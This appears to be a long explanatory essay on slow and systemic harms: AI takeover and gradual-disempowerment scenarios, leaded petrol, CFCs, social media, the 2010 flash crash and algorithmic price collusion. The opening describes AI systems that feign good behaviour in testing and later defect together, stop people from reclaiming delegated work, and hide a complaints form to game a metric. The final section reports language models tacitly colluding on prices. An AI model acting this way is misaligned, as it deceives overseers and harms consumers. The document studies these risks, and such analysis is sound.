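Christiano also described a more sudden failure. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training and give them more responsibility, so a system that wants influence has a good reason to perform well. Testing for good behaviour may only favour systems that are good at appearing well behaved. Such systems could be useful for years, until a war or cyberattack gave them more to gain from breaking the rules, and then many might fail at once.

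He said he didn't know how often training would produce systems like this. Developers might avoid them, because they change their systems gradually and could arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any is clever enough to pretend. The slow failure is harder to rule out because it doesn't require any AI to have a motive. The complaints software could hide the form simply because its training rewarded whatever reduced complaints.

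Both failures get harder to reverse as people hand over more work. In Filan and Christiano (2021), a podcast interview, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people might have no other way to get that work done, and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back.

### A process that doesn't need a particular culprit

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) shifted attention from individual AI systems to the competition between them. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to continue when somebody disturbs it and doesn't depend on who plays which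 part.

In his main story, companies adopt software that advises managers, then software that replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind. Automated mines, builders and factories increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. People are pleased with the cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies threaten their survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

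Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. Each version ends the same way because competition favours faster production. The market for diplomas was a small real example, since it made little difference which college relaxed its checks first.

Critics have asked at what point the automated companies stop serving their owners. If an AI chief executive served its shareholders, it would warn them that the drinking water was running out, and they would tell it to change course. On this view, the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and talking about processes adds little to the explanation.

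Defenders of the story answer that owners could give up control one reasonable step at a time. Suppose a board meets its AI chief executive every week to check its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have stopped holding them, so the board tells the AI to carry on alone, and it obeys. Every board would prefer all of them to slow down, but no board wants to be the only one. The boards need an agreement with each other to solve this. Better alignment between each AI and its board wouldn't solve it, although it might make the unsupervised decisions less harmful.

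The outcome depends heavily on how much the checks slow a company's growth. If they make it grow 2% a year more slowly than a rival of the same size, it will be half the rival's size after about 35 years. If the difference is only 0.1% a year, that will take about 700 years, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate. In the long run, a rich automated economy may well be able to look after people at very little cost, as some critics argue. It could cost more in the early years, because a company that responds in a week may lose most of its customers to one that responds in a minute.

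### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of argument from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and the fighting, and taxes come from companies that employ hardly anyone, a government has less reason to do what its citizens want, even if no AI seizes power. These changes can reinforce each other, for example when automated companies use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them.

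Some oil-rich states offer a rough comparison. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and many such governments treat their citizens badly. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found any. This suggests that people would do better to secure their political rights before they lose their economic importance.

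Sceptics can point out that people would still have votes and shares. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians still court them because they vote. A believer in gradual disempowerment might reply that votes and shares are worth little unless somebody carries out the decisions. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. But this reply relies on disobedient AI, and the argument was supposed to work without it. A better reply is that people could keep their formal powers and use them badly. Christiano also imagines investors who try to do good with their profits, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

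Genewein and colleagues give a reason to expect people to stay involved. Even a very powerful AI would need people to use it to produce output that people find worthwhile. They also expect that some tasks may still require humans, who would then become economic bottlenecks. Those people would have bargaining power for a while, but Genewein and colleagues note that the bottlenecks would also increase the pressure to automate the tasks.

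### One unintended agent, or none

Many AI systems could combine into a single agent that nobody meant to build. Or they could remain separate, each doing its own job, while their combined effects drift toward an outcome that none of them aims for. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible AI society that would lean toward the first result, an enormous collective of similar systems that constantly share what they learn. They also describe one that would lean toward the second, a changing mixture of different systems that deal with one another through something like a market.

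In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) study harm that arises when AI systems interact and that no single system's behaviour can explain. Their electricity grid scenario includes trading software that makes the market volatile by herding, and trading software that colludes without an explicit agreement. The herding looks like drift, while the collusion looks more like the work of a single monopolist, although each program may be acting only for itself.

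In 2026, writing on AI safety began to use the word "macroagent" for any process that optimises something and has agents among its parts, such as a company, a team of AI models or a market. The proposal describes each macroagent by its shared memory, rules and members. Shared memory includes a company's files, or a market's posted prices and ownership records. The name is a little misleading, because most macroagents don't count as agents even under this proposal. But the description is useful to investigators, because inspecting members one at a time may reveal nothing wrong even when the rules reward cutting corners.

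In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the AI model Claude, Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. He wants the theory to treat a company and its employees as the same type of object, so that it can describe conflicts between them or cases where the company gains agency at its employees' expense. He says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from a collection of agents, so in practice he uses Dennett's criterion.

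A reviewer of the dialogue proposed a simple model that shows how agents can have aims when their group has none. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and the outcome is the resulting pair of faces. A choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. If both players flip, each player's choice passes this test, because flipping is the best way to beat an opponent who would anticipate anything else.

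The pair's choice fails. If one agent controlled both players and gave each outcome a value $u$, two coin flips would be worth

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)\right]$$

The average value of the four outcomes can't be higher than the value of the best one, so the agent could always do at least as well by picking the best outcome directly. No preferences over the outcomes therefore make two coin flips the single best choice. Jørgensen and colleagues address a similar question for more realistic groups with their test of whether one decision maker can stand in for many.

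### Evidence that would tell them apart

Resilience alone isn't enough to identify a collective agent. If a regulator shuts down one automated company and others take over its business, they could be a single agent replacing a lost part or rivals competing for its customers. Critch notes that one could define an agent as a process that runs on other agents and continues when one of them is interfered with. But he advises against treating the processes he describes as agents, because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth.

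Better evidence would come from cases where the group's supposed goal conflicts with a member's own interest. Suppose AI systems run six heater companies, and all six charge high prices. A regulator gives one company the chance to sell heaters cheaply to a large buyer, at a profit and without its rivals ever finding out. If the company takes the deal, the high prices probably depended on each company's own interest. If it refuses and the others later make up its loss, a single group goal predicts the result better than self-interest does. The deal has to be secret because fear of a price war could also lead a self-interested company to refuse it.

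Changing the rules for everyone would provide more evidence. If competition is driving a harmful practice, removing the reward for it should make the practice fade, as capping student loans did for lax enrolment. A collective agent would instead look for another route to its goal. Separate companies will also look for new ways to make money, so investigators would need to find moves that make sense only as part of a joint plan. For example, one company might close a profitable factory so that another could use its electricity, without getting anything in return.

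Investigators could also read the messages between the six systems, cut the connection and see whether prices fall. But if all six companies use the same AI model, each copy may be able to work out what the others will do without messages. Investigators would then have to give some of the companies a different model and see whether prices fell.

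## Technologies whose harm appears slowly

An investigator who replaces the software in a few companies may see within weeks whether prices fall. Other harms take decades to show, and by then people may have arranged much of their lives around the technology causing the harm.

A slow harm has three features. The injury appears some time after the exposure. It affects many people slightly, so hardly anyone can tell that they have been harmed. And people come to depend on the technology before there is evidence of the harm.

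A harm that is small for each person can be large across a population. In 1979 the American researcher Herbert Needleman linked lead in children's milk teeth to a loss of about five IQ points, and manufacturers dismissed the loss as small. No parent would notice a five-point loss in one child. But if scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, about 23 children in every 1,000 score below 70. If every child loses five points, that number rises to 48, and the number scoring above 130 falls from 23 to 10.

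The British scholar David Collingridge described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do, because the harm is delayed and thinly spread. By the time they know, they depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could detect and correct cheaply.

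### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol only partly fits Collingridge's dilemma, because the warnings came at the start. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes what happened to those warnings. It is a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes from the European Environment Agency (2001 and 2013) that mostly cover hazards on which governments acted too late.

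In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead prevented "knock", which happens when fuel ignites too early in an engine. Alcohol worked too. That October Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised how cleanly it burned, although he thought alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. General Motors and the chemical company DuPont chose lead, which they expected to be more profitable. They set up the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of the advertising.

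In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would settle on busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors about the danger. Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

By the end of 1924, at least eleven workers who made the lead additive for petrol had died. Workers at the DuPont factory hallucinated insects so often that they called it "the house of butterflies". New York State banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Ethyl's president called the additive an "apparent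 gift of God". The conference lasted less than seven hours, and nobody discussed alternatives.

A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and asked for publicly funded research to continue. The Public Health Service never carried out that research. For the next 40 years, Ethyl and General Motors ran and paid for all the studies of the additive.

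The leading researcher in those years was the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, who later became an officer of General Motors. He compared workers who handled the additive with colleagues in the same factory who didn't, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was natural and fairly harmless. When critics objected that the second group had also breathed the fumes, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson used ancient ice and other clean samples to show that industry had raised the lead in people's bodies everywhere far above its natural level, so Kehoe had never had an unexposed group. After Patterson refused Ethyl's offer of research money, he lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

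Concern about health might not have been enough to end the use of lead. In 1970 General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl eight years earlier, announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, but officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that somebody would find a substitute for platinum and bring lead back. In 1973 they therefore also limited lead on health grounds. The industry claimed this would waste a million barrels of oil a day; the EPA estimated 30,000. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but an appeal court upheld the limits in 1976.

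The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. Blood levels closely followed the amount of lead in petrol, although petrol doesn't account for all of the fall, because manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans and household paint during this period.

The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries were still using it in 2002. UNEP and its partners then helped governments upgrade refineries and overcome resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. In 2010 two former executives of Octel, a British manufacturer of the lead additive, were convicted of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. UNEP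 estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Companies developed these gases in the 1920s to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants, and later used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. For more than 40 years nobody knew that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

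DuPont was among the first to ask where ozone-depleting gases went. In a 1972 invitation to other manufacturers, it called it "prudent" to investigate any effects on plants and animals (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Nineteen companies eventually funded at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories.

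In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and is then free to destroy more. Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray. A trade magazine suggested that they were Soviet agents, and manufacturers bought full-page advertisements questioning the science.

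Spray cans were easy to make without CFCs. The household products company SC Johnson broke with the rest of the industry and advertised CFC-free cans, and most American firms had followed by the time the government banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) report in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* that such products had made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976. Most of Europe kept using CFCs in spray cans, though, and growth in other uses soon offset the reduction from the early bans.

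Scientists had expected no noticeable ozone loss until the middle of the twenty-first century, but in 1981 Antarctic research stations recorded a drop of about 20%. Nobody published the result that year, and Japanese scientists who reported it in 1984 missed its significance. In May 1985 a British team led by Joseph Farman announced the loss that became known as the ozone hole, and blamed CFCs before anyone had proved the connection.

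Two years later, about two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It began with modest limits on CFCs and a related group of chemicals, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments later added more chemicals and a fund to help poorer countries switch. By 2017 they had phased out 99% of the substances the protocol controls. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman wrote that the problem's likely end was due to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

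The damage outlasts the emissions. One common type, CFC-12, has an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years, so the share of a 1987 release still in the air in 2026 is roughly

$$e^{-39/102} \approx 0.68$$

Willi and colleagues argue that countries already had the technology in the mid-1970s to make many of the changes they made later, and that the ozone layer would have recovered sooner if they had acted then. They don't blame governments for waiting, given how uncertain the science was in 1974.

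### Why lead took longer

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First warning of harm to the public | 1922 | 1974 |
| First binding national limits in the United States | 1973, upheld in 1976 | 1978 |
| Worldwide action | UN-led campaign from 2002 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Use over, or nearly over | 2021 | 99% phased out by 2017 |

Leaded petrol was phased out 99 years after the first warning about it, and CFCs were almost phased out within 43 years of theirs. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper but only started the phase-out, so the more familiar comparison of those 13 years with a century for leaded petrol exaggerates the difference.

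Much of the difference probably comes from what companies could sell instead. Alternatives for spray cans were often cheaper than CFCs. For other uses, experts estimated in 1987 that new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make, but the large producers were well placed to supply them. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives made it easier for governments to act. Ethyl's owners were not well placed to profit from alcohol, because other firms could make it. Refineries also needed investment to produce unleaded petrol, and drivers kept their old cars for years.

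Independent scientists also began studying CFCs sooner. Manufacturers attacked Molina and Rowland but never controlled ozone research the way Ethyl and General Motors had controlled research on lead.

Lead mostly harms people near the road, so each government could decide for itself how long to tolerate it. CFCs damage the ozone layer that everyone shares, wherever they are released. Governments therefore had a reason to want a treaty, but they were also tempted to let others make the sacrifices. The trade restrictions helped to remove that temptation.

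Collingridge's dilemma fits CFCs better than leaded petrol. In 1925 people already had good reason to suspect that leaded petrol was harmful, and they could have switched fairly cheaply. They lacked proof, and the conference left the doctors to supply it.

### False alarms

Anyone who studies only disasters will conclude that regulators should always act on early warnings. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the first volume, Maynard complained that we cannot know how often regulators get things right. The second volume tried to answer a related criticism, that precaution leads to many needless rules.

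In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the feared risk didn't exist. Only four cases met both conditions. About a third were real risks, including damage to the ozone layer, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

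One of the four was the American swine flu programme of 1976. A soldier died of a new strain, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, and the precaution had caused some deaths and cost a lot of money.

The study shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it can't show how common false alarms are. Some of the unsettled cases may turn out to be harmless, and Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. The study also leaves out scares that never led to regulation, which can do harm too, as when parents refused a safe measles vaccine.

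### What researchers know about social media and teenagers

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in her *Nature* review of the book that the evidence doesn't support this, and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research didn't show that social media had changed adolescent health across the population.

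Survey estimates of the link between technology use and teenagers' well-being depend on what researchers measure. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), used data on more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) separated social media from other screen use, and girls from boys, and for girls they found correlations of around 0.2 in some of the data, or about 4% of the variation. Neither result shows what caused what.

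Experiments can provide better evidence. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election, and compared them with people who left for one week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.09, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed studies lasting several weeks with very short ones, in which people may feel worse because they miss their phones.

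Like the loss of five IQ points, these effects are small for an individual but can add up across a population. Suppose 10% of a million teenagers score above the cut-off for depression. If everyone's score rises by 0.06 standard deviations, about 11,000 more will cross it. This estimate assumes that a result from adults applies to teenagers, which nobody has established.

Most of these experiments also have the same problem as Kehoe's. Someone who leaves Instagram still has friends who use it, and still attends a school or works in an office that it has changed. Comparing whole communities avoids this. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges, which gained access to Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth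 of the effect of losing a job. But that was an early version of Facebook, and the students weren't children.

Together, the experiments and the college study suggest that social media does a small amount of harm on average, and possibly more to some girls. They don't show that it caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

### A dose that changes every week

Social media companies hold much of the best evidence about their products, as Ethyl and General Motors once did. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. The company replied that journalists had misrepresented small surveys. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because they didn't have the data.

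Users depend on the platforms partly because other people use them. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students stayed on it. But the students would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave. So a person may keep using a platform that they would rather nobody used.

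The comparison with chemicals is weakest when it comes to measuring exposure. A doctor can measure lead in blood, and a microgram of lead is the same substance in every child. An hour on a feed may mean friends' holiday photos for one teenager and extreme diets for another. Companies may also redesign a feed every week, so a careful study can describe a product that no longer exists when the study is published.

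A platform can obey a rule about one feature and change another the same afternoon, while a chemical company needs years to build a factory for a new product. Tetraethyl lead didn't change when governments restricted it. Chemical companies responded to the Montreal Protocol by selling new gases, but regulators could name each one. Some of the gases turned out to warm the climate, and governments added these to the treaty in 2016.

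A feed's makers can repair it much faster than anyone can remove CFCs from the air. But repairing the feed may not undo its effects, since people on X kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

### Slow harm from AI

Some of the harms people fear from AI, such as a large cyberattack, would be obvious at once. Others, such as the gradual loss of a skill, would appear slowly, as the harm from leaded petrol did. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. But if AI was the cause, no patient could have noticed, and the clinics came to need the software more as their doctors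 got worse at working without it.

Gradual disempowerment would be a slow harm on a much larger scale, and clinicians could not measure it. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the second volume, judged that people were adopting technology faster while policymaking on complex problems had slowed. Companies may already have stopped training staff to do a job by the time researchers find out what was lost by handing it to AI.

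### Whose motives mattered

Tetraethyl lead harmed people for a century without having any aims. The people who made and defended it had the motives that kept it on sale, and those motives are easiest to see when their circumstances changed. General Motors promoted leaded petrol while it owned part of Ethyl, which sold the additive. It turned against leaded petrol after it had sold its share and needed to protect catalytic converters from lead, although lead was no more poisonous in 1970 than in 1925.

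DuPont made both lead additives for petrol and CFCs. It fought limits on lead in court in the 1970s, but supported international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it had substitutes to develop. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company wouldn't spend $100 million developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. This is one opponent's memory of a conversation over a good deal of wine, but it fits what the company did. Profit may not fully explain why DuPont changed its position on CFCs, because by 1986 the ozone hole had made the danger much harder to deny.

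Some people defended leaded petrol for reasons other than money. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, told the 1925 conference that it was safe. A week earlier he had written privately that he agreed with a colleague who wanted to stop the public from using lead, but feared that such restrictions would hold back human progress and threaten the country's survival. Kehoe seems to have believed his own theory. When a journal asked him to review Patterson's paper, he recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it.

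These differences matter for deciding whom to blame, but regulators could act without resolving them. The court that upheld the American limits in 1976 considered the danger from lead and didn't need to decide whether anyone at Ethyl had meant to cause it.

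## Why harm is hard to stop in a system no one fully understands

Collingridge's dilemma explains why evidence of harm tends to come late, but people sometimes can't stop a harm even while they are watching it happen. Unlike the regulators who took lead out of petrol, they often have nothing definite to remove from a feed or a stock market.

### Knowledge in pieces

Hayek admired markets for using knowledge that no single person has, but scattered knowledge also makes harm hard to trace. Suppose a video platform starts favouring videos that people watch to the end. An engineer knows about the change, a moderator knows that complaints about extreme diets have doubled, and a school nurse knows that more girls are fainting in the afternoon. Each has an ordinary explanation for what they see, and the nurse has probably never met anyone who works for the platform.

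Putting the three of them in a room would help, but might not be enough. Darius and colleagues point out that a system can behave badly even when its parts behave well. For example, Narayanan notes in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a new road can slow all the traffic in a network.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. One route starts with its narrow road and the other ends with it. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road takes 20 minutes and every journey takes 65. The city then opens a very short link between the two narrow roads. Every driver now does best to use both narrow roads. But with all 4,000 cars on it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes, so the journey takes 80. No driver gains by going back to an old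 route, which would now take 85 minutes.

### Small tests of large changes

If the city had tested the new link with only ten drivers, the trial would have succeeded, because their journeys would have taken about 40 minutes instead of 65.

Platforms' experiments on their feeds have the same weakness. Narayanan explains that comparing two groups of users works only if each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. Suppose a new ranking rewards insults. While 1% of users have it, a politician gains almost nothing by being ruder. Once everyone has it, politicians write more rudely. If the company keeps 1% of users on the old ranking for comparison, those users will read the same ruder politicians, so the two groups may look alike even if the harm is large.

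Tests can also end too soon. Facebook found that sending people more notifications increased their use of the site at first but reduced it over a year. Companies seldom run tests that long, and they make many other changes in the meantime.

### Nowhere to switch it off

Australia's consumer regulator had to sue colleges one at a time because nobody was in charge of the market for diplomas. American shares trade on about a dozen exchanges, so when one exchange slowed trading in a share in 2010, traders could often keep trading it elsewhere.

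A platform's managers can switch off its feed algorithm, but they earn their living from it. Switching it off also may not undo its effects, as the experiment on X suggested.

### People who learn the rules

Any rule changes the behaviour of the people it applies to. Very few people click on online adverts, so an advert with a picture of earwax can succeed even if it disgusts nearly everyone, as long as one viewer in a thousand clicks on it. Narayanan thinks advertisers have learned to exploit this. If a platform banned pictures of earwax, advertisers would presumably run more of the toenail fungus pictures they already use. How people behaved before a rule is therefore an unreliable guide to how they will behave after it.

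### When the obstacles combine

The American sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that some systems have serious accidents, despite competent staff and plenty of safety devices, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that there is no slack for correcting a mistake.

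A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetable error can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and engineers know what will happen if it bursts. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

Charles Perrow thought that people who run complex, tightly coupled systems face contradictory requirements. They need freedom to investigate and improvise on the spot because the system is complex, but they also need to follow a plan immediately because tight coupling lets failures spread quickly. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

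Complexity makes it more likely that knowledge will be scattered and that tests will mislead. Tight coupling removes the time people need to share what they know or find something to switch off. A feed is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can usually still reverse a bad change a week later. A stock market in which programs react to one another within thousandths of a second is both complex and tightly coupled. Critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins have objected that Perrow's two properties are too vague to measure, and this does make Perrow's theory better at explaining accidents than at predicting them.

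### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in a few minutes and soon recovered nearly all of them. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account, by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares. It concentrates on the E-mini, a futures contract that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large companies.

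| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders start selling too. The E-mini falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
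| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. The exchange's software pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-mini steadies and then recovers. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares and funds keep falling. |
| 3:08 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels. |

The mutual fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If traders then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000 in a minute, the program would try to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived.

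Many trading firms had set their software to stop when prices moved too sharply. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market just when sellers needed them. The pause in futures trading didn't cover individual shares. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and returned to nearly $40 within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

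The crash could happen without anyone wanting it. The mutual fund company was protecting itself against a fall in the value of shares it already owned. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the economist Bart Yueshen reports an estimate that selling in those conditions cost the company between $99 million and $230 million.

### A long argument about the cause

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses records of which account made each E-mini trade. It concludes that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could react.

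CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, told regulators soon after the crash that it had so far found no evidence of improper trading. In 2015 the American government charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. On the day of the crash, he used software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and they made up 20% to 29% of all waiting sell orders. But he cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

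In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied waiting orders at millisecond intervals and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no relationship with later price movements. They thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, and preferred the official explanation of a large, poorly executed sale in an already volatile market. Yueshen and Albert Menkveld found that prices on different exchanges had diverged before the crash, which would have made it harder for buyers and sellers on different exchanges to trade with each other. Yueshen nevertheless wrote that nobody understood the true cause.

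### How the exchange could stop it

No one at the exchange knew any of this when its software paused trading. The software checked for orders that could push the price too far at once. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The E-mini reopened slightly higher and rose almost 4% in three minutes.

A pause could work there because the E-mini traded on only one platform, so traders could not move elsewhere. The exchange had written the rule beforehand, and its software could apply it automatically. The pause also did little harm, since hardly anyone suffers from being unable to trade for five seconds. By contrast, people depended on leaded petrol to get to work, so nobody could have stopped selling it for an afternoon to see what happened.

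The pause may not have caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades were arriving up to 90 seconds late during the crash. The system then began to label them as late, and prices started to recover at about the same time. The labels may have reassured buyers, or the pause may have made it possible to sort out the data. But futures stopped falling at the pause, while many shares that had no pause kept falling. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses across the fragmented share markets.

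### High prices without an agreement

A crash is at least easy to notice. Pricing software can keep prices too high for years in a market that looks perfectly calm.

Competition law in America and Europe forbids rivals to agree on prices, but it generally allows a petrol station to look at the price across the road and decide not to undercut it. Suppose two stations each make a profit of 10 a day at a high price. Either could cut its price and make 18 for one day, but the other would retaliate, and both would then make 6 a day. If an owner values tomorrow's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of today's, it pays to keep the price high when

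$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 18 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which is true if $\delta$ is at least two-thirds. A patient owner can work this out alone, without speaking to anyone. With five stations sharing the same total profits, each would make 4 at the high price and 2.4 in a price war. Undercutting would still bring in 18 for a day, so $\delta$ would have to be about 0.90. High prices are therefore harder to sustain when there are more sellers.

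In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple software could learn to behave like this. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and keeps a running score of how well each one works. In the main experiment, two programs repeatedly set prices against each other and ended up earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. But the programs took impractically long to learn this.

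Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two models set prices for competing firms. They told each model to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a computer. The models could communicate only through their prices. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the same happened with GPT-5.2 in a later version of the paper.

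A few lines in the instructions made a large difference. When the researchers repeated that long-term profit was what mattered, profits came close to a monopolist's. When they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The models' written reasoning often included references to the danger of a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers reran the experiment from an earlier point, replacing a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices.

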